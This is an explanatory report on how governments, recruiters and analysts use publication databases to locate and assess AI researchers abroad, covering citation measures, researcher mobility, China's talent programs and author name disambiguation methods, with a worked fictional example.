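# How governments and companies use publication records to find and recruit AI researchers abroad

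## What a publication record reveals about a researcher

Governments and companies can find many AI researchers abroad through their published papers. A paper lists its authors, usually with the university or company each works for, along with its date and the earlier papers it cites. Large databases such as OpenAlex, Scopus, Web of Science and AMiner, a Chinese database that recruiters also use, make these details searchable. Anyone with access can look up who works on a technique, how often other researchers cite them and where they worked five years ago, without contacting them.

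Recruiters search publication records for candidates. Security officials use them to screen researchers, for instance by checking a visa applicant's past employers and co-authors. Scholars and policy analysts use them to count how many researchers each country trains, attracts and loses. "Surveillance" here means the systematic monitoring of named people through open records, using information the researchers supplied themselves, though mostly for other reasons. Recruiting and screening fit that definition directly. Counting fits it less well because a finished count contains no names, but the analyst often has to look people up one by one to produce it.

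### Databases and author profiles

OpenAlex is a good example of a publication database because it is free and has detailed documentation. Its *Data reference* describes linked entries for papers, authors, institutions, funders and topics. For every name on a paper, OpenAlex stores the position in the author list (first, middle or last), an author number, the institution and its country. Where it has one, it also stores the author's ORCID iD, a permanent number that stays with a researcher through changes of name or job.

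An author profile is the set of papers, employers and co-authors that a database assigns to one person. According to OpenAlex's *Authors Overview*, the database computes almost everything on a profile from the papers. The employer history comes from the addresses on the papers, and the "last known" institution comes from the most recent one. A researcher who changed jobs in January and has published nothing since will still appear at the old employer. OpenAlex holds more than 100 million profiles, and only about one in ten has an ORCID iD. For the rest, software has to match papers to people, and it makes mistakes.

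Users can filter OpenAlex's researcher profiles by field, country and number of papers, and sort them by a measure of standing called the h-index. A single query can therefore return a ranked list of, for example, AI researchers whose latest paper came from a Canadian institution.

### Six papers by one researcher

The table lists six papers that a fictional machine-learning researcher published over eight years, all on ways to train neural networks with less computing power. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference.

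| Year | Employer stated on the paper | Published in | Authors | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | University in Beijing | Workshop | 3, including her supervisor | 14 |
| 2019 | Same university in Beijing | Journal | 5, including her supervisor and someone at a military-run institute | 3 |
| 2020 | University in Toronto | NeurIPS | 4; she is first | 220 |
| 2022 | University in Toronto, then the one in Beijing | Journal | 6, including her Beijing supervisor | 41 |
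| 2024 | Company in California | NeurIPS | 7; she is first | 65 |
| 2025 | Same company | Report on a new AI model | 300, in alphabetical order | 900 |

The titles of her papers show her field, but her standing is harder to judge. The papers have 1,243 citations between them, but 900 of those belong to a model report she wrote with 299 other people. The h-index is less sensitive to a single highly cited paper. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed it in 2005 as the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Her six papers, from most to least cited, have 900, 220, 65, 41, 14 and 3 citations. Her h-index is 5, because the top five papers each have at least five citations but the sixth has only 3. Without the model report, her total would fall to 343 citations, while her h-index would only fall to 4.

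In *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, Hirsch also compared total citations with the square of h and found that, among physicists, the total was typically three to five times as large. This researcher's total is about 50 times the square of her h. Hirsch treated a ratio far above the usual range as a sign that a few highly cited papers, perhaps with many co-authors, had inflated the total.

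The index has weaknesses, most of which Hirsch pointed out. Typical values differ between fields, people who publish in large teams score too high, and someone with a few very influential papers scores too low. The index also can't exceed a researcher's number of papers, so it barely separates people early in their careers. Hirsch's rough standard for a successful physicist was one point of h per year of work. The invented researcher, with 5 points after seven years, is slightly behind that. But most recruiters in machine learning would probably care more about her first NeurIPS paper.

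A 2023 brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It drew up three lists of the top 100 AI researchers at US institutions, one by number of papers, one by citations and one by h-index. The lists contained 217 different people, out of a possible 300. Of the 100 most-cited researchers, 61 worked in industry, more than on the other two lists combined. A search by citations therefore mostly finds people in industry, while a search by h-index mostly finds professors.

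The author column shows her collaborators. Her Beijing supervisor is on three of the six papers, including one from after she left, so that relationship probably lasted. The first person listed on a machine-learning paper usually did most of the work, but this is only a convention, and OpenAlex warns that its position field records only the printed order. If a paper lists 300 names alphabetically, the order doesn't show who did what.

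### Changes of employer as a record of movement

The employer column runs from Beijing to Toronto to California. An analyst needs a rule to count moves from such a column. Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, put each person's papers in date order, took the first institution listed on each, and counted a move when a new institution appeared on two papers in a row. This keeps a short research visit from looking like a new job. By this rule, the invented researcher moved twice.

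*The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018) uses year-by-year publication records to separate two kinds of mobile researcher: migrants, who at some point drop the country of their first paper, and travelers, who add a second country and keep the first. She counts as a migrant because her 2020 paper has no Chinese address. Without that paper, her record up to 2022 would have made her a traveler, since her next paper lists both Toronto and Beijing. Of the nearly 16 million researchers in the study who published between 2008 and 2015, 3.7% were internationally mobile, and almost three quarters of those were travelers. Most of the 16 million had published only one or two papers, too few to show much movement.

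Publication records can show fairly accurately whether a researcher has moved abroad. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed people with US doctorates and at least five later papers. They classed someone as having left once papers with foreign addresses outnumbered those with US addresses for two years running, then compared the results with job histories that researchers had entered on ORCID. About 85% of the people classed as leavers had left, and the rule identified about 80% of all leavers. A stricter rule, which required four years abroad and greater confidence that each paper belonged to the right person, raised the first figure to 93% but lowered the second to 67%.

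The better setting depends on the use. A recruiter who wrongly concludes that someone has moved to Toronto wastes an email, but an official who makes the same mistake may hold up a visa. The strict rule is therefore easier to defend for visa decisions, even though it misses a third of real moves.

The dates of a researcher's moves are also approximate, because papers appear well after the work. Siraj and colleagues reconstructed the career of a scientist who began a research post in Seoul in 2014, but in their reconstruction the stay starts in November 2015.

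### Three readings of the same record

A recruiter for a university in Beijing would see a specialist in low-cost training methods, with two first-author papers at a leading conference and experience at a company that builds large models. The recruiter would discount the 900 citations. Her supervisor would be more useful, because the supervisor could make an introduction and say whether she might come back. The recruiter would see the fact that she once worked in Beijing as a reason to approach her.

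A visa officer in another country might begin with the 2019 paper, the least cited of the six, because of the co-author at the military-run institute. The officer might also ask why a researcher employed in Toronto in 2022 still listed a Beijing university. Either detail could point to a tie she should have declared, or could have an innocent explanation. The officer will know her nationality from her passport and application, but can't tell from the papers alone what the relationships involved.

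A migration scholar would record her as one person of Chinese origin who moved to Canada, then to the United States, and has not returned. The scholar has no interest in her name or the military-run institute. Some records will be wrong, but a large sample can tolerate that as long as the errors don't all lean the same way. The officer is deciding about one person, so other records can't offset an error in hers.

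Suppose that she is a Malaysian citizen who went to Beijing for her first degree. She never met the co-author from the military-run institute, whom the supervisor had invited. The 2022 paper lists Beijing because she had begun the work there. She joined the company late in 2022, spent 2023 on an internal system that the company will never describe in public, and has no intention of leaving California. All of this is consistent with the table, yet each of the three readers has drawn at least one wrong conclusion from it.

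### What the record leaves out

Nationality is the most important gap, because so much policy depends on it. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues treated the country of a researcher's first paper as the country of origin, and stated that this was neither birthplace nor citizenship. Later counts of AI researchers mostly use the country of the undergraduate degree, which would also classify the invented researcher as Chinese. Shvadron and colleagues had data from a US government survey that records the citizenship of new PhDs, but the data contained no names, so they could not link it to anyone's papers. CSET searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles, Wikipedia pages and media profiles for its 217 researchers, but made no claim about anyone's immigration status. *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012) had already recommended linking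 authors to CV databases that record education and nationality. It also found that papers track the move from a doctorate to a first research post better than the move from a master's degree to a doctorate.

Publication databases don't record researchers' pay or willingness to move. Two researchers with identical records may respond differently to the same offer, and a recruiter can find out only by asking them.

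A gap in a publication record is also hard to interpret. Siraj and colleagues found that 73% of the researchers who started in India and moved abroad had no recorded return. They treat this as an upper limit on permanent emigration, because some of these researchers may have gone home and stopped publishing.

Publication records miss unpublished work, which is a serious problem in AI because companies keep much of their research private. Job histories cover some of the people who don't appear in them. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) searched the job titles and descriptions in about 460 million US job records from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs for AI-related skills, and identified roughly 1.2 million AI workers. This method finds engineers who have never written a paper, but it gives much weaker evidence of their ability, since a job title is easier to get than a few hundred citations.

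### Why AI researchers are easy to find

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences with yearly deadlines, and they often also post a preprint (a public version released before or during review). Their publication records are therefore more up to date than they would be in a field that relies on slow journals. Companies also release technical reports on new models, some with hundreds of named authors. It is hard to tell from such a list what each person contributed, but a rival can use it as a partial staff list for the team.

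Conferences also collect career histories. NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to keep an up-to-date profile, with current employers and relevant publications, on OpenReview, the website that handles its paper reviews. An author who doesn't risks having the paper rejected without review. NeurIPS uses only the last three years of each person's education and employment, to keep people from reviewing their colleagues' work. The education and employment history is public, however, and the profile persists from one conference to the next. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, asks for all previous and current positions, with start and end years and the country of each institution. Such a profile would show the actual year the invented researcher moved to California, two years before her first paper from the company.

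Publishing at NeurIPS has also become a common marker of top researchers. The conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, and its author lists are public, so analysts can use them without deciding which citation measure to trust. Acceptance also counts as a distinction within the field. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, or MCML (2026), advertised its 110 papers at the 2026 conference and its workshops, and Mila (2026), an AI institute in Quebec, announced more than 90.

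A NeurIPS paper has become a less exclusive marker as the conference has grown. Accepted papers rose 64% in two years, from 3,222 in 2023 to 5,290 in 2025, according to MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, a listing of academic conferences. Submissions grew even faster, so the acceptance rate fell only slightly, from 26% to 24.5%. Anyone who uses the conference to define the top of the field has to allow for this growth when comparing years.

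## Talent programs and how they chose people, from the 1990s

Governments were recruiting scientists abroad long before publication databases made them easy to look up. One way is a talent program, in which a government offers money, posts or residence to bring chosen researchers to its country. China's programs go back to 1987, when its education ministry began giving grants to professors who returned from abroad. By the end of 2003 the ministry had paid 144 million yuan to 2,218 of them, according to the US National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). That comes to about 65,000 yuan each, or $9,000 at the 2024 exchange rate. A full-time recruit to the Thousand Talents program, which began in 2008, could get more than 50 times as much in research funding alone.

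### From Hundred Talents to Thousand Talents

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization with about a hundred institutes, started the Hundred Talents program in 1994. About 90% of the program's 2,145 awards went to people from abroad. Recipients could at first work part-time, but the academy ended this around 2004 because too many had accepted the award and then rarely appeared. The education ministry started the Changjiang Scholars program in 1998 to fund endowed professorships. By contrast, it made more part-time awards because so few people would commit to moving full-time.

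In 2008 the Chinese Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages the party's personnel, launched Thousand Talents. The department's director, Li Yuanchao, expected party leadership to bring people home full-time, but in a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 participants, 73.5% were part-time. The initial target was 2,000 recruits within ten years, and Zwetsloot (2020), in *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition*, put the total at around 7,000. However, thousands of participants came to China for only two or three months a year.

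A youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2010. It required full-time work in China, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). By contrast, the parent program often let recruits keep their US posts. In 2011 the party added a track for foreign experts with no Chinese ancestry.

| Program | Who could apply | What it offered | Obligation |
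|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred Talents (1994) | Scientists under 45 | More than 2 million yuan for research | Full-time work at a CAS institute, from about 2004 |
| Thousand Talents, full-time (2008) | Academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55 | 3.5 million yuan for research, 1 to 1.5 million to settle, 400,000 a year in extra salary | Full-time work in China |
| Thousand Talents, part-time | Researchers who kept a job abroad | 500,000 yuan for research, 30,000 a month while in China, an apartment | Two to three months a year |
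| Young Thousand Talents (2010) | Researchers under 40 with at least three years of postdoctoral work | 1 to 3 million yuan for research | Full-time work in China |
| Foreign experts (2011) | Non-Chinese experts up to 65 | 1 million yuan, plus 3 to 5 million from the employer for research | At least three years, nine months in each |

The foreign track did worst. The party wanted to recruit 500 to 1,000 people through it over about ten years, but Zwetsloot counts only 390 recruits in the first ten years.

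### How an employer nominated a candidate

Chinese employers normally applied to the state on behalf of the researchers they wanted. The CCP Central Organization Department's *Detailed Rules for the "Thousand Talents Program" High-Level Foreign Expert Project* (2011), which Georgetown's CSET translated, set out the steps for recruiting foreigners. The employer first approached the researcher and reached a preliminary understanding. It then filed a report with the provincial or ministerial office for foreign experts. The national foreign-experts agency had specialists assess the candidate, a second group of experts reviewed the case, and a central working group approved it. The employer signed a contract only after this approval. If the recruit later broke the contract, the employer could ask the state to end the project, stop its support and recover part of the money.

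An application form on the website of Shanghai University of Electric Power reflects the same arrangement. Applicants must name their current or intended employer in China and a contact person there.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Situation Report on CAS' Work on the "Youth Thousand Talents Program"* (2011) describes how reviewers assessed applicants in the youth branch's first round. Three specialists read each application, and at least two had to pass it. Software then matched the applicant with seven to 11 reviewers from a list of more than 7,600. Two of these had to be Thousand Talents recruits themselves. Finally, a panel of seven or eight experts, all Thousand Talents recruits, met and scored the candidates. Those who averaged 85 or more received 3 million yuan for laboratory research or 2 million for theoretical work. Those who averaged between 70 and 85 received a million less,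 and those with lower scores received nothing. The names of the successful candidates were then posted for public notice.

Of 1,033 applicants nationwide, 718 passed the first reading, 215 the second and 152 the panel. The second reading, for which an algorithm chose the reviewers, eliminated the most people. The academy's own 204 candidates had an average age of 35. Three quarters came from the United States, and only a tenth held a post equivalent to assistant professor or higher.

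In the later form of the Hundred Talents program, described in a guide from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), an institute created a senior position, researchers applied to the institute, and the institute sent its choice to the academy for approval. Senior applicants from overseas normally had to be professors no older than 50. For younger candidates, the employer also had to write an appraisal of their political stances and research integrity.

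### How employers found people to nominate

The 2011 rules for foreigners start after the employer has a candidate in mind. Employers had to find candidates themselves, and many were bad at it. In the first youth round, 63 of the academy's 107 units nominated nobody. The academy blamed a tight deadline and, above all, too little preparatory contact with researchers overseas. The 63 included the Institute of Automation, the Institute of Computing Technology and the Institute of Software, which were among the units closest to AI.

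The government had tried to help with its own lists. A 2007 education ministry plan called for local governments to build databases of the skills they lacked. It also called for education counselors at Chinese embassies and consulates to build matching datasets of Chinese-born researchers in their area and find out who was "inclined to return". Once Thousand Talents began, cities announced targets. Beijing promised 500 recruits in five years and Guangzhou 300. Jinan, an inland city, promised 150, which the National Academies consider beyond its capabilities. It sent officials to New York, Silicon Valley and Toronto to look for recruits. Missing a target reportedly did not harm an official's career.

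Many Chinese professional associations abroad also helped publicize the programs with party support, according to Zwetsloot. The National Association of Scholars' *Hunting the Phoenix* describes a 2020 report by Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which identified 600 overseas recruiting stations, or groups and offices that look for candidates on behalf of Chinese agencies. The figure gives an idea of the network's reach, but not of how many people each station recruited.

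Personal contacts probably mattered more than publicity, though the National Academies have only anecdotal evidence for this. They also cite a finding by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, that China had attracted few high-quality researchers without existing ties to the country.

Publications mattered more once a candidate had been identified. *How Does the Chinese Government Select and Funding High-Level Talents* lists them among the main criteria that local governments use, along with honorary titles, overseas study and past funding. Chinese funding programs for young scientists often set an age limit of 45, or even 38, and require many papers. Shao Feng, a member of the academy, told Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2021) that some applicants choose unimportant problems because work on them is more likely to be published.

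### Quieter successors after 2018

US officials came to see the programs as a security threat, and investigations and bans followed. In 2019 China merged the full-time, part-time, entrepreneur, youth and foreign tracks of Thousand Talents into a High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program. Strider's *The Quiet Rebranding of China's Global Talent Pipeline* reports that references to the old name disappeared from official websites and that Chinese officials told foreign governments the program had ended. Strider is a private security-intelligence company with a commercial interest in the threat, but the National Academies also describe programs changing their names to avoid outside scrutiny.

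The nomination procedure continued after the merger. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2023) notes that under the 2019 program, too, foreigners could not apply directly and needed a Chinese company, university or institute to apply for them. Part-time work also continued. One set of rules for foreign experts that CSET translated required as little as one month a year in China on an individual project.

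The main replacement for Thousand Talents is Qiming, a program under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. Much of the public information about it comes from a Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2023). Reuters reviewed more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023 and spoke to three people with knowledge of the matter. The investigation found that China had revived its recruiting two years after it stopped promoting Thousand Talents. Typical signing bonuses were 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), with subsidies for buying a home. Qiming covers scientific and technological fields, including semiconductors. Its entry requirements and its recruits' duties are much harder to establish than those of the earlier programs, whose rules Chinese universities and institutes had put online.

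The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that people who described themselves as recruiters did advertise Qiming on LinkedIn and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Other programs stayed public. In 2025 the Beijing Institute of Technology invited young scientists overseas, including foreigners, to apply through it to a science fund, according to China Services Info's *BIT opens 2025 program for overseas outstanding young talents* (2025).

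### Who accepted, and how they did afterwards

The best evidence on results concerns the youth branch. In 2023, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published a study in *Science* of the branch's first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* summarizes the design and results. The study first compared more than 300 people who accepted an offer with 73 who turned one down.

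The people who declined had published somewhat more than those who accepted, 2.93 papers a year against 2.39. They were also far more likely to have a faculty post abroad (89% against 14%), and their research grants averaged $30,365 a year against $4,439. The program appealed mostly to good researchers who did not yet have their own laboratory. Those who accepted still ranked in the top 15% for output among early-career researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames, while those who declined ranked in the top 10%.

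The two groups started from such different positions that comparing their later careers would be a poor test of the program. The study therefore matched each returnee with scientists who had similar education and early publications but stayed in academia abroad. After the move, returnees published 27% more papers than their matches. They had slightly fewer papers as first author but 144% more as last author, the position that in most laboratory sciences goes to the head of the group. After adjusting for funding and team size, returnees had about 40% more last-author papers.

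Adjusting for money and access to students also removes part of the program's own effect, because these were much of what China offered. The adjusted figure indicates only whether returnees did better for reasons other than having more money and staff. The unadjusted figure is closer to what a government would want to know before paying for such a program.

Neither figure cleanly measures cause and effect. Matching made the groups alike in their degrees and papers, but the returnees had also passed three rounds of review, and the reviewers may have spotted promise that the papers did not yet show. People who expected to do well in China were also more likely to accept. Both kinds of selection would make the program look better than it was. Returnees also received a large grant and moved country at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

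Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, partly separated the two. They looked up 1,563 youth awardees in OpenAlex and compared them with scientists who had moved to China without the award and with scientists who had not moved between countries. They matched people on field, career start and total output, then weighted the matches so that the groups' papers and citations followed the same yearly path before the move. After the move, awardees published about 0.9 more papers a year than the other movers and received 18% more citations. Compared with the scientists who had not moved, they published 2.1 more papers a year and received 34% more citations.

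The first comparison suggests that the award itself helped, beyond any benefit of moving. But when Huang and colleagues compared publications, they found suitable matches among the other movers for only 555 of the 1,563 awardees. They believe that many of the rest were too accomplished to match, so the estimate may not hold for the strongest recruits. Gains were larger in fields that need money for staff and equipment than in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues count computer science among those fields. This is the closest result to one on AI, which neither study examined separately.

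A talent program can help the people it selects without much affecting how many return. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counted 31 scientists who returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, with more than half of the overall total coming from the United States. But Zwetsloot cites surveys in which many returnees had never heard of the talent programs and had come back for personal reasons or good jobs. The programs also had no visible effect on new AI graduates during the programs' busiest years. From 2014 through 2018, about 90% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates at US universities stayed in the United States.

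China still struggles to recruit people with no ties to the country, even with large grants and a new visa for scientists. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved in the opposite direction, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In *Where China stands in the global race for talent* (2024), MERICS considers other Asian economies and less developed countries a more likely source of recruits.

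### Programs in other countries

Other countries also compete with China for researchers. Huang and colleagues mention the US EB-1 visa and Germany's researcher visa, which make it easier for skilled people to move but leave the job offer to an employer. Russia has run programs more like China's, though much smaller. In 2012, its government set up Project 5-100, which gave 21 universities a total of 86 billion rubles (about $1 billion at the 2024 rate) and required each to fill at least 10% of its academic posts with foreigners. The project aimed to get five Russian universities into the world's top 100 by 2020, but failed.

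ITMO University in Saint Petersburg, Russia, began a fellowship program in 2014 that used publication records more explicitly than any of the Chinese rules described above. It set a minimum h-index for most of its tracks: 4 for a postdoctoral researcher, 7 for a fellow leading a team and 20 for a research professor. The invented researcher with six papers, whose h-index is 5, would qualify on that measure as a postdoc but not as a fellow. Once recruited, postdocs had to produce two more papers and fellows three. Pay was modest, at about $1,300 a month for a postdoc and $2,300 for a fellow.

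### Ordinary competition or covert transfer

China's programs can be seen as a well-funded version of what other countries do, and the youth branch best supports this view. CSET's *The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military* analyzed public lists of all 3,586 disclosed awardees from 2011 to 2018, two thirds of whom were working in the United States when they got the offer. A clear majority had offers from leading civilian universities. About 300, or 8%, had offers from 11 institutions that belong to China's defense industry or work closely with it. Because the youth branch required a full-time move, the former employer knew that the researcher had left, and the researcher took knowledge from that employer only once, as in any job change.

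The argument that talent programs were used for covert technology transfer rests mainly on their part-time awards. The National Academies explain that a part-time recruit could carry knowledge to China repeatedly, and might set up a laboratory there that mirrored the one in the United States. A US intelligence analysis quoted in OODA Loop's *Pentagon* said the purpose of Thousand Talents was "legal and illicit transfer" of US technology and know-how. Of the 2,629 recruits the analysis covered, 44% worked in medicine, life or health sciences and only 8% in computer sciences. The US Department of Defense's *FY23 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* (2024) names Thousand Talents and Hundred Talents as threats to national security, but it also names Project 5-100, so being listed is weak evidence of espionage.

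Strider's *Los Alamos Club* (2026) traced at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. At least 59 of them returned through Thousand Talents or its youth branch. Most of these cases are less worrying, because 98 of the scientists were postdocs and 49 were visiting scholars, and Strider (2022) acknowledged in an earlier edition that such people have no access to the most sensitive research. The other 15 are more concerning because they had been permanent research staff, 13 of them joined Chinese government talent programs, and at least one had held a clearance for top-secret nuclear information.

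A scientist may take valuable knowledge to China without breaking any law or contract. When researchers hid something, it was often a second job that they kept from a US employer or funder. Publication records can't show whether a researcher declared a second job, even when a paper lists a second address. The secrecy since 2018 is also hard to interpret, because China would have reason to protect its recruits from US investigators whether or not they had done anything wrong.

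## How databases tell authors apart

Finding, screening and counting researchers through their papers all depend on deciding which papers belong to which person, a task specialists call name disambiguation. It is hard because many researchers share names. *Web-Scale Academic Name Disambiguation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that AMiner listed more than 10,000 authors called Yang Yang in January 2023. About one in ten names on the site belonged to more than 100 people.

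A database can merge two people into one profile, or split one person across several. A merged profile gives a researcher someone else's papers, employers and co-authors, while a split profile hides part of a career. Merging is harder to notice because, as Porter explains in *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026), somebody eventually spots a missing paper, but a profile that contains another person's work just looks fuller.

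### Why Chinese and Korean names suffer most

China uses only about 2,000 family names, and the 100 most common cover around 87% of people, according to She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*. Chinese researchers also typically have no middle name or initial to tell them apart. Given names vary much more, but mostly in their characters, which are lost when international journals print names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. For example, 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become Wang Wei. When She and colleagues converted the author names on 65,241 Chinese physics papers to pinyin, the number of different names fell from 81,177 to 68,601.

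About half of Korea's population is called Kim, Lee or Park, according to *The myth of the academic superstar* (Harzing, 2026). Harzing, a management scholar who also studies citation data, examined the ranking of the most-cited 1% of researchers that Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, produces. The ranking's most productive entry, "Y Wang", was credited with about 40 articles a day for ten years. In Harzing's 2015 analysis, the figure was nine a day. Of the 100 most productive entries in the new analysis, 92 had Chinese names, six had Korean names and two had Indian names.

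Clarivate's ranking barely separates researchers who share a name. It lists people by surname and initials only, so "Y Wang" could be hundreds or even thousands of researchers. Full names help a lot. In economics and business, all 100 of the most productive entries in Clarivate's ranking had Chinese, Korean or Indian names. In a ranking based on Scopus, which gives full names, most of the top 100 had English or Western European names.

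### ArnetMiner's method

Jie Tang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, built ArnetMiner with colleagues to collect papers from online libraries and match them with details from researchers' home pages. It went online in 2006, according to Tang's slides *AMiner (ArnetMiner)*, and later became AMiner. *ArnetMiner*, a 2008 paper by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, describes how the system separated people with the same name.

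The program looked for links between each pair of papers with an author of that name, and gave each kind of link a weight. A user's confirmation that the papers belonged together counted for 1.0, a shared co-author for 0.7, a citation from one paper to the other for 0.3, and publication in the same journal or conference for 0.2. The program also counted indirect links, where a co-author of one paper had written something else with a co-author of the other.

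The program then assigned each paper to the person whose papers it most resembled, based on these links and the words in the papers. After each round it updated its description of each person and reassigned the papers, stopping when none moved from one person to another. Without the links, its score on a test fell by about 45 points out of 100. Shared co-authors made the largest difference.

The test covered only 14 names, six of them from the team's own laboratory. One of the harder names, Lei Wang, appeared on 109 papers by 40 people. Tang and colleagues also gave the program the number of people who shared each name, which a real database would not have.

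### From a pile of papers to a profile

Many newer systems follow similar steps. A detailed recent example is GRAND-HC, which Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) say is already used in an academic database with more than a billion entries. Suppose the invented researcher with six papers is named Wang Wei, and GRAND-HC has to build her profile.

The database first gathers every paper published under the name Wang Wei or a variant such as "Wei Wang" or "W Wang". This saves a great deal of work because the program only has to compare papers within the group.

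Next, the program compares papers in pairs. It checks whether they share co-authors, whether Wang Wei gives the same employer on both, and whether they appeared at the same conference or in the same journal. A language model called BERT turns each paper's title, abstract and other details into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar topics get similar lists. The program also considers the year. Chen and colleagues found that shared co-authors were the most useful link and a shared conference or journal the least useful, and that the year helped little.

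The invented researcher's supervisor connects her papers from 2018, 2019 and 2022. Her Toronto address connects the 2022 paper to the one from 2020. The two papers from California list the same employer, but only their topic and one NeurIPS appearance connect them to the other four. A cautious program might therefore give her two profiles, one ending in Toronto and another beginning in California, and the data would not show her move to the United States.

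An employer is a good clue to a researcher's identity, but it changes when the researcher moves, which is a problem for anyone who studies migration. Chen and colleagues describe a Yang Yang who moved from Tsinghua to Zhejiang University after graduating and ended up with two profiles. AMiner also assigned one of his Tsinghua papers to a different Yang Yang, because the two shared a co-author.

Once the program has compared the papers, it estimates how many people share the name. It starts with each paper in its own group and keeps joining the two closest groups until the number of groups matches the estimate. If the estimate is too low, some groups will combine papers by different people. In one set of test names, an average of 62 people shared each name, but two older methods estimated 27 and 46. GRAND-HC does better on average, though it still estimated 125 people for "J Yu" when there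 were 346.

People with few papers are the most likely to end up in someone else's profile. For nearly 40% of the ambiguous names Sun and colleagues examined, one person had written more than half the papers. A program trained on such data mostly learns to recognize prolific authors. To counter this, GRAND-HC is trained with four times as much weight on the pairs it gets wrong as on those it gets right.

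Finally, the database has to assign new papers to authors. AMiner was receiving more than 500,000 a month by 2023, too many to sort the whole database again each time. Instead, a program compares each new paper with the existing profiles and either adds it to the best match or opens a new profile. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 recent assignments of papers from the preprint site arXiv by hand, 90 were right. Errors can build up, because a wrongly assigned paper becomes part of the profile that the program compares with later papers. Nearly half of AMiner's new papers also arrived without any employer listed.

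### Scoring the result

Computer scientists usually score these systems by looking at pairs of papers:

- Pairwise precision is the number of pairs that the program correctly put together, divided by all the pairs it put together.
- Pairwise recall is the number of pairs that the program correctly put together, divided by all the pairs that belong together.

Suppose two people with the same name have written 40 and 60 papers, and a database merges them into one profile. The first person's papers form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and the second's form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770. The merged profile keeps all 2,550 of these pairs together, so recall is 100%. But its 100 papers form 4,950 pairs in total, so precision is 2,550 / 4,950, or about 52%.

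Now suppose that one person has written 100 papers and the database splits them into profiles of 40 and 60. Precision is 100% and recall is about 52%. Many studies combine the two measures into a single score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 68% in both cases, although one database has merged different people's papers and the other has split one person's. In *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026) propose separate measures for merging and splitting because the two errors can have such different consequences.

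Pairwise scores also give more weight to prolific authors. If a database merges someone with 95 papers and someone with five, precision is still 90%, even though the second person no longer has a separate profile. That person might be a promising doctoral student, the kind of researcher recruiters want to find early.

For a long time, the tests for programs that tell authors apart were too easy. *CONNA* (2019), which describes a system for assigning new papers to authors, reports that on a popular dataset from a 2013 contest, programs could identify the right person about 99% of the time once they used co-authors' names. WhoIsWho, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from AMiner data, is much harder. More than ten annotators spent about 24 working months each sorting over a million papers by more than 70,000 authors, who shared about 1,000 names, about 87% of them Chinese. A check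 of 1,000 papers found only four errors. But Chen and colleagues left out authors with an h-index below 5, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how well programs identify students and recent graduates.

| System | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArnetMiner (2008) | 14 names | 91% | 92% |
| AMiner's method (2018) | WhoIsWho, first version | 78% | 56% |
| GRAND-HC (2026) | WhoIsWho, first version | 81% | 91% |
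| Qwen3-4B, a small language model (2025) | WhoIsWho, first version | 60% | 67% |
| Chen and colleagues' program (2023) | WhoIsWho, third version | 83% | 96% |

The 2008 scores are high because the test was small and fairly easy. The three results on the first version of WhoIsWho allow a fairer comparison. Between 2018 and 2026, recall rose from 56% to 91% while precision barely changed. Programs became much better at grouping one person's papers together but only slightly better at keeping different people's papers apart. Sun and colleagues gave GRAND-HC the true number of people for this test, but its F1 hardly changed when it estimated the number instead.

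She and her colleagues tried to measure how much pinyin reduces accuracy. They ran the same program on names written in Chinese characters and in pinyin, then had two annotators judge 80 pairs of authors with identical names. The program made no wrong merges with characters and two with pinyin, which lowered its precision to 95%. Recall was about 80% in both cases. The test probably understates the effect of pinyin, because the names in each pair were identical even in characters. That excluded people like 王伟 and 王威, whose names look the same only in pinyin.

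### What language models add

Qwen3-4B did badly because it was given only the text of the papers, without the links between co-authors. Larger language models do much better when they have other evidence. In *LEAD*, Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025) matched an official register of Italian academics with Scopus profiles by combining a model's analysis of titles, abstracts and keywords with an analysis of citations. On 606 deliberately difficult cases, the combination was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 65% for accepting every proposed match.

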